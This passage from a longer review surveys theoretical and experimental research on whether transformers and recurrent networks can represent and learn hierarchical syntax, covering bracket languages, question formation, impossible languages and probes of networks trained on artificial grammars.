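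Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot handle brackets of unlimited length and depth. He began with hard attention, in which each head takes information from only the highest-scoring position. His proof fixes a small share of the symbols so that they attract every head in the lowest layer, so that layer depends on only a few of the other symbols. Repeating this step for each higher layer shows that the output depends on a limited number of symbols, however long the string is. If the first fifth of a long string is all opening brackets and the last fifth is all closing ones, whether the string balances still depends on the middle, but most of the middle has no effect on the network's answer.

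Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn showed that in such networks, changing one symbol in a string of n symbols changes the final activity by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Changing a single bracket from round to square can change which closing bracket must come next, but in a long enough string the network's predictions will barely change.

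The same proof covers deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, a task with no hierarchy. But a hard-attention transformer can recognize a standard example of a context-free language, strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, because one letter in the wrong half is enough to reject a string. So the difficulty lies in tasks where nearly every symbol can change the answer, such as checking nested brackets.

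Hahn was cautious about applying his results to language because they concern strings of unlimited length. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that makes no mistakes. For similar reasons, some theories of human sentence processing in which the reader retrieves earlier chunks by attending to them predict that people have trouble with nested clauses.

### Nesting with a limit

Clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep in actual speech and writing. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, therefore studied strings with k kinds of bracket and at most m open at once. A recurrent network whose units each hold p bits can be in only 2^(dp) different states if it has d units. Unlimited nesting would require an unlimited number of states, so no such network can manage it. With a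 limit of m, the network must distinguish k^m possible sequences of open brackets, which gives

2^(dp) ≥ k^m, and so d ≥ (m log₂ k) / p

Hewitt and colleagues then built networks that come within a constant factor of this minimum. Their hidden state works as a stack, a list in which an opening bracket adds an entry and a closing one removes the latest. For 100,000 kinds of bracket and a depth of three, the minimum is about 50 bits, and an LSTM, a common recurrent network with learned gates on its memory, needs 150 units. It needs so few because it represents the sequence of open brackets by its parts, whereas a network with a separate unit for each possible sequence would need about 10²⁰.

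Transformers can handle bounded depth too. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions, one of which uses hard attention and one more layer than there are levels of nesting. In each layer, every bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours, and matching pairs cancel. The next layer works on what remains. In ([])[], the square pairs disappear in the first layer and the round pair in the second. Hahn's theorem does not apply because the depth is limited, so a network can have enough layers.

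The other design uses ordinary soft attention and only two layers. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. In `()[()`, the depths are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position, which is the bracket to close next. In this example it is the square bracket, since the first round bracket also has depth 1 but comes earlier. The network doesn't keep a stack. Under some extra assumptions the design also works for unlimited depth, because it normalizes its activity between layers in a way that can amplify the small differences in Hahn's proof.

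In Yao and colleagues' construction, position in the sequence combined with a count gives the right bracket every time, although Marcus called position an "ultimately inadequate" stand-in for structure. The construction needs numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. This is a small requirement, because a network needs that much precision just to tell the positions apart.

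Brackets are simpler than grammars, which have many symbols and rules. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed transformers that predict the next word for context-free grammars without recursion. For a grammar with d levels, their network has d transformer layers, each of which handles one level of the tree, from the bottom up. Attention gathers the parts of a phrase, then a small network looks up the rule they fit and records the symbol for the whole phrase. Another 5d + 7 simple layers then work out which words can follow. The number of sentences can grow exponentially, while the network grows much more slowly, in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and the square of the number of rules. A finite-state machine for the same grammar would need exponentially more states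 as depth increases.

The construction's weak point is its dependence on tree shapes. It would be small for the artificial sentences of Cagnetta and colleagues, which all had the same tree shape. But ordinary English has an enormous number of shapes, and Nandakumar and colleagues concede that their bound is loose for collections of real sentences. Their attention weights also depend only on the positions of words, which makes the proof easier but is not how language models normally work.

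### Why writing out steps helps

Grammars with unbounded nesting are harder for transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a transformer that answers in one pass, with a fixed number of layers and precision that grows logarithmically with input length, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ excludes many problems that ordinary computers solve quickly. Evaluating arbitrarily nested formulas of true and false, such as "(true and false) or true", is probably one of them.

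In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed that a transformer can recognize any context-free language if it repeats some of its layers about log N times for a string of N symbols and has roughly N⁶ blank symbols added as workspace. Their method needs few repetitions because it splits a parse tree into pieces of similar size, and it checks a very large number of candidate pieces in parallel. For a sentence of 20 words, N⁶ is 64 million blank symbols. If the grammar never gives a string more than one tree, N³ is enough, or 8,000 for the same sentence, with somewhat more repetitions. In their experiments, extra layers and workspace improved accuracy by four to eight percentage points on the hardest languages.

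Repeating the computation matters more than adding workspace. *Looped Transformers* (2026) summarizes the proof that adding any reasonable number of blank symbols does not, by itself, take a transformer of fixed depth beyond TC⁰. Parsing requires a chain of steps that depend on earlier results, and a fixed number of layers limits the length of that chain.

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, gives a language model more passes through its layers. Each new word requires another pass, which can use the words already written. To decide whether a string such as 1101 has an even number of ones, the model can write 1, 0, 0, 1, a running record that switches between 0 and 1 at every one in the input. Each step depends only on one new digit and the last result, so a few layers are enough for a string of any length. Hahn's theorem does not cover this procedure, because the number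 of passes grows with the length of the string.

The general proof works similarly. The written words record what a simple computer, a Turing machine, has done so far. At each step the transformer locates the machine's reading head, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol it left. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, if the number of written steps may grow polynomially with the input, transformers can recognize exactly the languages that computers recognize in polynomial time. These include all context-free languages, which standard parsing algorithms handle in time proportional to N³. Logarithmic growth in the number of steps is not enough, and leaves the transformer within TC⁰. The limits on a single pass are therefore real, but we can conclude little from them about a present-day chatbot that can write at length before it answers.

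### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These theorems establish that suitable weights exist. The researchers knew the grammar and chose the weights themselves, whereas training has to find them through small adjustments based on example sentences. Nandakumar and colleagues regard the gap between their construction and what gradient descent produces as a central open problem. A few theorems do cover learning, but only for narrow families of artificial grammars.

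A network large enough to represent hierarchical structure can still fail to learn it in a way that generalizes. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on strings of nested brackets with limited depth and tested them on longer strings. Networks that used either of the two standard ways of encoding position generalized poorly. Networks that instead encoded each position as a single number, its place divided by the length of the string, were almost perfectly accurate.

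Marcus's copying experiment is a plainer example. The network learned to copy every number when it trained on every number, so suitable weights existed, but it did not find them when it trained only on even numbers. Many of the objections that Bolhuis and colleagues raise against language models are also about learning. They object that models need far more text than children do, and that models pick up rules based on linear word order, rules that no human language uses. Both objections bear on whether a network would learn to use a tree when a simpler rule also fits its training sentences, but neither shows that a network cannot represent one.

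## Will a network learn a hierarchical rule when a word-order rule also fits the data?

English turns "The boy can swim" into a question by moving the auxiliary (helping verb) "can" to the front. This fits both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The boy who can swim will sing". The word-order rule moves "can", which is in the relative clause "who can swim", and produces the ungrammatical "Can the boy who swim will sing?" The hierarchical rule moves "will", because the main clause is "the boy will sing", and produces the correct question, "Will the boy who can swim sing?"

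Chomsky used this kind of example in his argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children almost never hear a question that separates the two rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that puts such questions at less than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children. Yet English-speaking children consistently use the hierarchical rule from about the age of four and a half. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with a bias towards rules about structure. Ordinary neural networks have no such rule built in, so researchers can use them to test whether a learner needs one.

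### Training data that fit both rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, turned the argument into an experiment. They wrote a small context-free grammar for a 66-word fragment of English, populated mainly by animals, and generated 120,000 training sentences from it. A marker at the end of each sentence told the network either to copy it or to turn it into a question. The researchers held out one combination:

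```
                                  copy        turn into a question
no relative clause                trained     trained
relative clause on the object     trained     trained
relative clause on the subject    trained     held out
```

In every question the networks trained on, the first auxiliary was also the main one, as in "the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep", so both rules fit. The networks had also seen subjects containing a clause, because they were trained to copy sentences like "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak". The test had 10,000 questions in which the first auxiliary was not the main one. Few networks got a whole question right, so the researchers looked only at the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved.

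They trained 1,200 recurrent networks, using 100 random starting points for each combination of three types of recurrent unit, with or without attention, and two versions of the language. The units were a simple one, the LSTM, and the GRU, a gated design similar to the LSTM. Only the GRU with attention showed a strong preference for the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTMs did the same, but one LSTM with attention was almost perfect, so the random starting point could change which rule a network learned.

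The researchers also trained probes to identify the main auxiliary from each network's hidden state at the end of the sentence. The probes succeeded for all the GRU and LSTM designs, including those that moved the wrong word. Those networks had the information they needed but had learned the wrong rule for using it.

In the second version of the language, auxiliaries agreed with their subjects in number, as in "the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks". All six designs moved the main auxiliary more often when trained on this version, even though the questions were just as ambiguous. The evidence of hierarchy in agreement affected how the networks learned to form questions.

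First-word scores overstate the networks' success, though. About a fifth of the outputs from the GRU with attention put the correct auxiliary first but also kept it in its original position, as in "could his newt who can giggle could swim", a mistake that children make too. Another quarter put the correct auxiliary first but deleted the wrong one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim". The psychologists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama never observed that error in children.

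### A second task, and networks shaped like trees

A network might move the main auxiliary for reasons peculiar to questions. To check this, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, added a task in which networks changed past-tense sentences into the present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", agreement with the subject gives "swims", and agreement with the nearest noun gives "swim". The two rules always gave the same answer in training. The researchers also tested networks that combine words in pairs, following a parse tree that comes with each sentence. The table shows how often some of the networks followed the hierarchical rule on held-out sentences (medians over 100 runs):

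```

questions   tense
GRU, no attention                                  1%         4%
GRU, attention based on location                  78%         0%
simple recurrent network, attention on content    64%         0%
GRU, with brackets written into the text          35%         0%
tree-shaped GRU, correct parse trees              99%        94%
tree-shaped GRU, same branching every time         5%         7%
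```

The recurrent networks that did well on questions matched the verb to the nearest noun on every tense example, so a general preference for hierarchy does not explain why they chose the main auxiliary in questions. Only the tree-shaped network with correct parse trees followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. An ordinary GRU did not, even when brackets in the text marked the parse, and a tree-shaped network given the wrong trees did no better than one given none.

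The tree-shaped network, even with correct trees, preferred the hierarchical rule only when the data fit both rules. When the training questions clearly followed the word-order rule, it learned that rule perfectly. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least for a learner that has only text. The result was good evidence for Marcus's claims that training will not find the structure and that engineers have to add it. The researchers warned, however, that their data lacked many cues children have, such as intonation and the situation in which a sentence is spoken.

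### Training on ordinary text first

The networks in the 2018 and 2020 studies were trained only on sentences built from a few dozen English words, many of them animal names. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) repeated the question experiment with T5 and BART, two transformers that Google and Facebook had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and with multilingual versions of both. The researchers then trained these models on 100,000 more examples in English or German, about half of which only required copying the input sentence.

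They also tested passives. The hierarchical rule turns "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" into "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns". A rule that moves the second noun phrase to the front turns it into "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". As before, both rules fit the training examples.

On held-out English questions, T5 moved the main auxiliary 87% of the time, BART 96%, multilingual T5 99% and multilingual BART 59%. A small transformer and an LSTM, both trained only on the task, did so 7% and 11% of the time, and nearly all their errors followed the word-order rule. On passives, T5 and BART scored 100%, and the networks without earlier training scored about 5%. When Mueller and colleagues reset the large models' weights to random values before training them on the task, the models mostly relied on word order. Since the architecture was the same,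 the preference for hierarchy had come from the text used in the large models' earlier training.

This weakens the case for building trees in, but it doesn't answer Chomsky's argument. Large collections of text contain questions with a clause inside the subject, so T5 and BART were probably trained on examples that distinguish the two rules. They were also trained on far more language than any child hears. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, later varied the size of the networks and the amount and kind of training text. According to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), they found that networks generalized hierarchically more readily when they were first trained on simpler language of the kind people use with children.

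### Hierarchical rules that appear late

Transformers can learn the hierarchical rule from the small artificial datasets alone if researchers train them for long enough. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with two to ten layers on the question and tense data from the 2020 study. They trained each model for 300,000 steps, using ten random starting points at each depth. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence soon levelled off near its maximum. Earlier researchers had stopped training at about this point because there seemed to be nothing left to improve.

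Accuracy on the held-out sentences kept rising long after the networks had mastered their training examples. At the best network depth, average accuracy rose from under 40% to almost 90% on questions, and from under 50% to almost 80% on tense. The term "grokking" for this delayed generalization comes from earlier work on small arithmetic-like tasks.

Most networks of intermediate depth eventually learned the hierarchical rule, but very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. This may explain some earlier failures, since those studies used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled one that follows a tree, and networks of the best depth scored highest.

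### Why next-word prediction favours the tree

The transformers in this study were also language models, trained to predict every next word, whereas the earlier networks were trained only to produce an output sentence from an input sentence. Kabir Ahuja, Vidhisha Balachandran and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025) by training transformers on the same kind of artificial data with several objectives. Next-word prediction consistently led to the hierarchical rule, while the other objectives often did not. One objective that often failed was the same as next-word prediction except that it ignored the network's errors on the input sentence.

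To predict the word after "the walruses that the newt does confuse", a network has to choose "do" over "does", so it has to match the verb to "walruses" rather than to the nearer noun "newt". A network that reads the whole sentence and copies it out can reproduce "do" without learning why it is plural. Knowing the structure of ordinary statements therefore helps a network predict the next word, and once it has learned that structure, it needs to learn little more to acquire the hierarchical rule for questions.

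Ahuja and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner scores each possible grammar G by

P(G | data) ∝ P(G) × P(data | G)

The first factor, the prior, is larger for shorter grammars. The second, the likelihood, is larger for grammars that allow the sentences in the data and few others, because each grammar divides a total probability of one among all the sentences it allows.

The 2018 grammar shows how the prior can favour a tree. Leaving out the vocabulary and the full stop, it has ten rules, which take 41 symbols to write down. It uses the same noun-phrase rules for subjects and objects. A grammar without phrases could list every possible sequence of word types. A noun phrase has five forms (bare, with a prepositional phrase, or with one of three kinds of relative clause), so there are 5 sequences for sentences without an object and 25 for sentences with one. Listing all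 30 takes 376 symbols. A finite-state grammar, which generates a sentence from left to right, can be shorter than the list. But it has to describe the noun phrase twice, once before the main verb and once after it, because it cannot return to where it was in the sentence after finishing a phrase.

A preference for short grammars would, on its own, favour a grammar that ignores agreement, but the likelihood corrects for this. If a grammar allows a singular or a plural main verb after any subject, half its probability goes to sentences that never occur, so each sentence in the data gets half the probability that a grammar with agreement would give it. After 100 sentences, its likelihood is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, which far outweighs the advantage of being a few rules shorter.

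Ahuja and colleagues compared such scores for hierarchical and finite-state grammars on different artificial datasets. Transformers tended to generalize hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the better score. This correlation doesn't show that gradient descent carries out anything like the Bayesian calculation. When the researchers pruned their trained networks, removing some of the parts, they found that the same model contained one subnetwork that followed the tree and another that followed word order.

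On this account, the word-order rule fits the questions in the training data as well as the hierarchical rule does, but it belongs to a grammar that describes the rest of the language less well. The data as a whole were therefore not ambiguous. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier had already made this point about children in 2011, using a Bayesian model that picked a hierarchical grammar over a linear one. Their model was given both kinds of grammar, whereas the transformers were given only strings of words. At least for these artificial languages, Marcus was wrong that learning from correlations would not find hierarchical structure.

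### Training on as much language as a child hears

Results are less clear for real speech, which is messier than zoo English. Yang and colleagues built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what children have heard by the age of five, plus one of 100 million. About three quarters of the words in the smaller sets came from speech, including talk to children and film subtitles. They tested the networks on question formation and three other constructions that linguists use in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. The networks did better than chance after training on only 10 million words, but they gained less from additional text than children do.

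*Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* (Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports separate scores for questions. Each item paired a correct question, such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", with one that moved the wrong auxiliary. A transformer passed if it assigned the correct version a higher probability. Guessing would give 50%, and scores ran from about 56% to 64%, with almost no improvement between 10 and 100 million words of training text. Yang also tried the longer training that Murty and colleagues propose, running a six-layer network for 300,000 steps. Most scores fell after the first 50,000. This was a single run, but it gives some reason to doubt that the late switch to a hierarchical rule carries over from artificial to natural sentences.

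Giving the networks a bias towards nesting did not help much either. In one experiment, training them briefly on strings of brackets before any English improved their scores on broad tests of grammar but lowered their scores on question formation.

### Impossible languages

Question formation tests which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data. Other experiments train networks on rules that no human language uses. If a network learns these as easily as it learns English, its learning biases differ from those of humans. Chomsky argued in his 2023 essay "The False Promise of ChatGPT" that language models do learn both equally easily.

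Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, altered English text in several ways and trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, from scratch on each version. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others replaced verb endings with a separate marker four words after the verb, a rule that depends on counting. Every altered language was harder to learn than English, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts new text poorly. Futrell and Mahowald, two of the study's authors, attribute the gap to biases in the network that suit the structure of language but need not be specific to it.

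The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the most important comparison did not test constituency. The counting rule put the marker four words after the verb, and the control put it directly after the verb. Both rules specify a position in the string, and neither mentions a phrase. A test of constituency would compare a marker that follows the verb's whole object, however long, with one that follows a fixed number of words. Futrell and Mahowald themselves describe a bias in language models that would produce the result without any trees. This bias, which they call information locality, is a preference for languages in which words that help predict each other stand close together. It would be enough to make a marker four words away harder to learn.

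The experiments in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) have a similar weakness. Wang and Ma trained small GPT-2 models and LSTMs on English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English in which the position of a negation depended on whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 did worst on reversed English, with a final prediction error up to 2.25 times that for normal English. But reversing a sentence mirrors its tree and keeps the words of each phrase together, so difficulty with reversed text is not evidence of a preference for trees.

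The negation rule is the better test because it depends on a count that ignores phrase boundaries. With this rule, GPT-2 did clearly worse than on English when the sentences were short and simple, but almost equally well on a larger collection of natural text. One misplaced word has little effect on an average over a long sentence, so the natural text may have hidden a difference. The LSTMs showed little difference between any of the languages. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once.

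Bolhuis and colleagues object that models can learn such rules at all, and Futrell and Mahowald answer that people may be able to learn them too. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as real Italian.

### From small networks to large ones

Large language models train on too much text for the question experiment to show which rule they would learn without examples that separate the two. A model trained on a trillion words, in sentences averaging 20 words, would see half a million such examples even if they made up only one sentence in 100,000. That rate is a hundredth of the upper limit estimated for speech to children. If the model then formed these questions correctly, it could have learned the rule from those examples. Researchers would instead need to test it on a construction for which its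 training text fits both rules.

Failures of small networks are also a poor guide to large ones. The recurrent networks of 2020 used word order because of their design, data and training, and later experiments changed the outcome by altering each of these. The best depth that Murty and colleagues found was for 100,000 artificial sentences, so it is weak evidence about a model with far more layers and data. The finding about training objectives is more relevant, because large language models also start by learning to predict the next word. This is a reason to expect hierarchical rules to be useful to them, but each model has to be tested to see whether it uses such rules.

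## Do networks trained on an artificial grammar recover its tree structure?

The experiments on question formation mostly judge a network by the sentences it produces. With an artificial grammar, researchers can also compare what the network has learned with the true tree, and they can make the language far too large to memorize.

The random hierarchy model, the family of grammars that Cagnetta and colleagues use, makes the arithmetic easy. All strings from one of these grammars have a tree of the same shape, and each level of the tree has its own set of symbols. The expansions of each symbol are random, except that no two symbols share one, so every string has only one possible tree. Suppose each level has four symbols, each symbol can expand into a pair in two ways, and the tree has five rounds of expansion. The grammar then has 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 rules, and its strings are 32 symbols long.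 Producing a string takes one choice among four root symbols and then 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices between two expansions, which gives

4 × 2³¹ ≈ 8.6 billion

different strings. A network that memorized the language would have to store billions of strings, while one that learned the rules would need only 40. Guessing doesn't help either, because only about one in two billion of the possible 32-symbol sequences is grammatical. If a network trains on a few million of these strings and then does well on new ones, it has learned something general, though not necessarily the tree.

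### A language model trained on digits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used grammars whose trees vary in shape, so a network also has to work out where each constituent begins and ends. In the five hardest of their seven main grammars, a root symbol expands through five levels of hidden symbols into the digits 1, 2 and 3. Each level has three symbols, and each hidden symbol has two to four possible expansions, each two or three symbols long. Most strings are between 200 and 350 digits long.

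Having so few symbols makes parsing harder because the same digits can arise in many ways. In one of the grammars, 3 3 is a complete constituent of one type and 3 3 1 is a complete constituent of another, so a reader who has seen only 3 3 can't tell whether the constituent is finished. The hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that a person with the rules would still need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

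The researchers trained a network with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 86 million weights, to predict the next digit. It started from random weights and trained for 100,000 steps on 4.9 billion digits, with no information about the grammar. The researchers then gave it the first 50 digits of new strings, let it write the rest, and checked the results with a parser. Most of the completed strings obeyed the grammar exactly. In a variant that replaced the three digits with 300 words, sorted into three separate classes, at least 98% of the strings were grammatical.

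The network's probabilities for the next digit were also close to the true ones. On the hardest grammar, the gap between the two, measured by KL divergence (zero when they match), was 0.0046 for the original GPT-2 design and 0.0004 for a version that encodes the distance between two digits instead of each digit's place in the sequence.

Memorization cannot explain this. Allen-Zhu and Li had the networks write 20,000 strings from the hardest grammar, worked out the tree of each one, and compared the sequences of hidden symbols four levels below the root. They found no repeats. Repeats become likely when the sample size nears the square root of the number of possibilities (the birthday paradox), so this suggests roughly 20,000² = 400 million possible sequences, several times the number of weights in the network.

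To look for the tree itself, the researchers trained linear probes on the network's last layer. For each digit, the probe had to name the hidden symbol above it at each level. On the hardest grammar, the probes were right this often:

```
levels above the digits        1      2      3      4      5
original GPT-2 design        100%    98%    94%    88%    86%
GPT-2 with distances         100%    98%    95%    93%    94%
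DeBERTa                      100%   100%    96%    84%    78%
untrained network             71%    50%    45%    59%    69%
```

The last row matters because a probe is itself trained and can extract some information even from a random network. DeBERTa is a transformer that fills in blanks in a text instead of predicting what comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li think it did worse near the root because it can usually fill a blank from the twenty or so surrounding digits, without parsing the whole string.

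### What the network would need to compute

Parsers for such grammars use dynamic programming, which solves each small subproblem once, keeps the answers in a table and combines them to solve larger ones. The toy grammar of cats and dogs is small enough to parse by hand. Number the gaps between the words:

```
0 cats 1 that 2 chase 3 dogs 4 sleep 5
```

The table entry DP(k, j, a) is 1 if the words between gap k and gap j can form a constituent of type a, and 0 if they can't. For a rule a → b c, the parser sets DP(k, j, a) to 1 if it finds a gap i in between such that DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) are both 1. Working up from single words, it gets:

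```
DP(0,1,N)    cats
DP(2,3,V)    chase
DP(3,4,NP)   dogs                    NP → N
DP(2,4,VP)   chase dogs              VP → V NP, with i = 3
DP(0,4,NP)   cats that chase dogs    NP → N that VP
DP(4,5,VP)   sleep                   VP → V
DP(0,5,S)    the whole sentence      S → NP VP, with i = 4
```

Some entries are 1 but are not part of the parse tree. "Cats that chase" could be a noun phrase and "dogs sleep" could be a sentence, so DP(0,3,NP) and DP(3,5,S) are also 1, but no rule joins them. The full table has 75 entries, for 15 stretches of words and five symbols. Thirteen of them are 1, and nine of those are the nodes of the parse tree, so a network that represents these nine represents the tree.

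Allen-Zhu and Li found that their networks keep this information at the ends of constituents. A probe could identify a constituent's type from the network's activity at or right next to the constituent's last digit. In the toy sentence, the entry for "cats that chase dogs" would be stored at "dogs" and the entry for the verb phrase "sleep" at "sleep". To fill in DP(0,5,S), the network has to look back from "sleep" to "dogs", the end of the previous constituent.

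Most of the attention depended only on the distance between tokens, but once the researchers subtracted the average for each distance, the remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring constituents. Predicting the next word takes a second table, which records what can follow each prefix. After "cats that chase dogs", DP(0,4,NP) is 1 and a sentence can start at gap 0, so the rule S → NP VP allows a verb phrase next. Prediction also requires looking back to the boundary where the current constituent began.

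The probes are better evidence than the attention pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network whose attention was fixed in advance, with each head averaging over a set number of preceding digits regardless of their values. Its attention could not pick out the ends of constituents, but probes recovered the tree from it about as well as from the best networks, and it predicted the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 design did. So a network can learn these grammars without parser-like attention. The researchers did not change the network's activity to see whether its output changed accordingly, and they ran each training only once. They also concede that nobody can say exactly which algorithm a network uses, because there are exponentially many ways to fill in the same table.

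### Learning the levels in order

In the same experiments, networks learned the tree from the bottom up. After 2,500 of the 100,000 training steps, probes identified the hidden symbol directly above a digit 99.5% of the time, but near the root they did no better than on an untrained network. Probe accuracy at the upper levels improved slowly for the rest of training.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, tracked this more closely with a method they call hierarchical filtering. Their strings had 16 symbols, generated by a tree that branched in two at each of four levels. They also made simplified versions of the grammar by removing the tree's structure one level at a time from the top. In the first version, symbols were related only within blocks of eight, in the next within blocks of four, and then within pairs. In the last, each symbol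 depended only on the root. For each version, they could calculate the best possible prediction for a missing symbol with an exact algorithm, belief propagation.

The researchers trained a transformer to predict a hidden symbol in strings from the full grammar, and compared its predictions with those of all five algorithms. During training, the predictions first matched the algorithm that relates each symbol only to the root, then the algorithms for larger and larger blocks, and finally the one for the full tree. Both the probabilities and the most likely answer matched. When the researchers trained a network to identify the root symbol in strings from one of the simplified grammars and tested it on strings from the full grammar, its accuracy exactly matched that of the algorithm that wrongly assumes the simplified grammar. This is hard to explain unless the network's calculation is close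 to the algorithm's.

The layers of the trained transformer also followed the order of the tree's levels. Attention in the lower layers linked neighbouring symbols, and attention in the higher layers linked larger blocks. A probe on layer n could identify hidden symbols up to about n levels above the string. In this experiment, the researchers had set the number of layers equal to the number of levels in the tree.

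### How correlations give away a hidden symbol

A learner that sees only strings can find a hidden symbol by comparing the contexts in which its expansions occur. Suppose a symbol can expand into either "a b" or "c d". The rest of the string depends on the symbol but not on which expansion it took, so "a b" and "c d" occur with the same neighbours equally often. A learner that groups pairs by their neighbours will put these two in one group, which corresponds to the hidden symbol. It can then treat the groups as symbols and repeat the procedure one level up. In these grammars, the learner reaches the tree through correlations between flat features, which Marcus objected are all that deep learning finds.

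The difficulty is that the correlations get weaker with distance in the tree, and a learner needs enough data to tell them from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how much. In the random hierarchy model with pairs, let v be the number of symbols at each level, m the number of expansions of each symbol, and f = m/v the share of all possible pairs that the grammar uses. To find the hidden symbols up to ℓ levels above the string, a transformer needs a number of training strings well above

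P = v m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

For a convolutional network, the exponent is only ℓ + 2. Convolutional networks, which people originally developed for images, apply the same weights at every position. Once such a network has learned to group the pairs in one place, it can group them everywhere, and then look for correlations with the groups themselves. According to the theory, a transformer has to find them in the original symbols, where they are weaker. For one of the grammars in the experiments, with v = 16, m = 4 and strings of 16 symbols, the formulas give these thresholds:

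```
levels of hidden symbols        1          2          3
transformer                 1,400     22,000    350,000
convolutional network       1,400      5,500     22,000
```

The grammar has 17 billion strings, so even the transformer's threshold is a tiny fraction of the language. For this grammar, the theory predicts that a convolutional network halves its remaining error with every doubling of the data, while a transformer needs four times as much data to do the same. Experiments on several grammars agreed with the predicted rates. Networks that look at the same small neighbourhoods but have separate weights at each position at first matched the convolutional ones, then slowed to the transformers' rate, so the advantage comes mainly from sharing weights. That advantage may not carry over to natural sentences, which have no fixed tree for a designer to copy.

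Cagnetta and colleagues also tested what the transformer kept about each constituent. They changed the training strings either by replacing a hidden symbol with a different one or by keeping the symbol and choosing another of its expansions. Once the network had learned a level, replacing a symbol at that level changed the network's last-layer activity a good deal, while choosing another expansion changed it very little. In English, this would be like a network responding strongly when a noun phrase becomes a verb phrase, but hardly at all when one noun phrase replaces another. A flat list of the words in a string would change in both cases.

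But networks don't always learn one level at a time. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, varied how many likely expansions each symbol has. They trained transformers to predict the last of four symbols generated by a two-level tree. In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely expansions, the network first learned to predict the last symbol from the one next to it, in a time proportional to the vocabulary size V. Its predictions then stopped improving for about a thousand times as long, until it began to use the first two symbols, after a time proportional to V³. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a handful, the network learned both levels together, in a time proportional to √V. Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the upper level take eight times as long to learn in a dense grammar, but only 1.4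 times as long in a sparse one. If the grammar of a natural language is more like the sparse ones, a smooth learning curve would not mean that a model had failed to learn the levels. So far the result covers only trees two levels deep.

### Theorems about what training can find

Most of these results are experiments, or calculations that rest on assumptions about how networks use correlations. There are a few proofs that a training procedure will find hierarchical structure, but they apply to restricted networks and procedures, and their relevance to language depends on their assumptions about the data.

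The simplest example comes from Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*. The input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the task is to learn a formula that uses ten of them. One formula is the product of all ten:

x₁x₂x₃ … x₁₀

The other is a sum that builds up to the same product:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂x₃ … x₁₀

A five-layer network learned the sum almost perfectly but learned nothing about the single product, even though the sum looks more complicated. Knowing nine of the ten numbers doesn't help predict whether their product is +1 or −1, so no smaller combination of inputs correlates with the answer. A learner would have to find the right ten numbers at once, and there are 30 million ways to choose ten from 30. With the sum, the network can first learn that x₁ helps, then find a number that combines usefully with x₁, and so on. A function has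 the staircase property if a learner can reach every term this way, building each on an earlier one.

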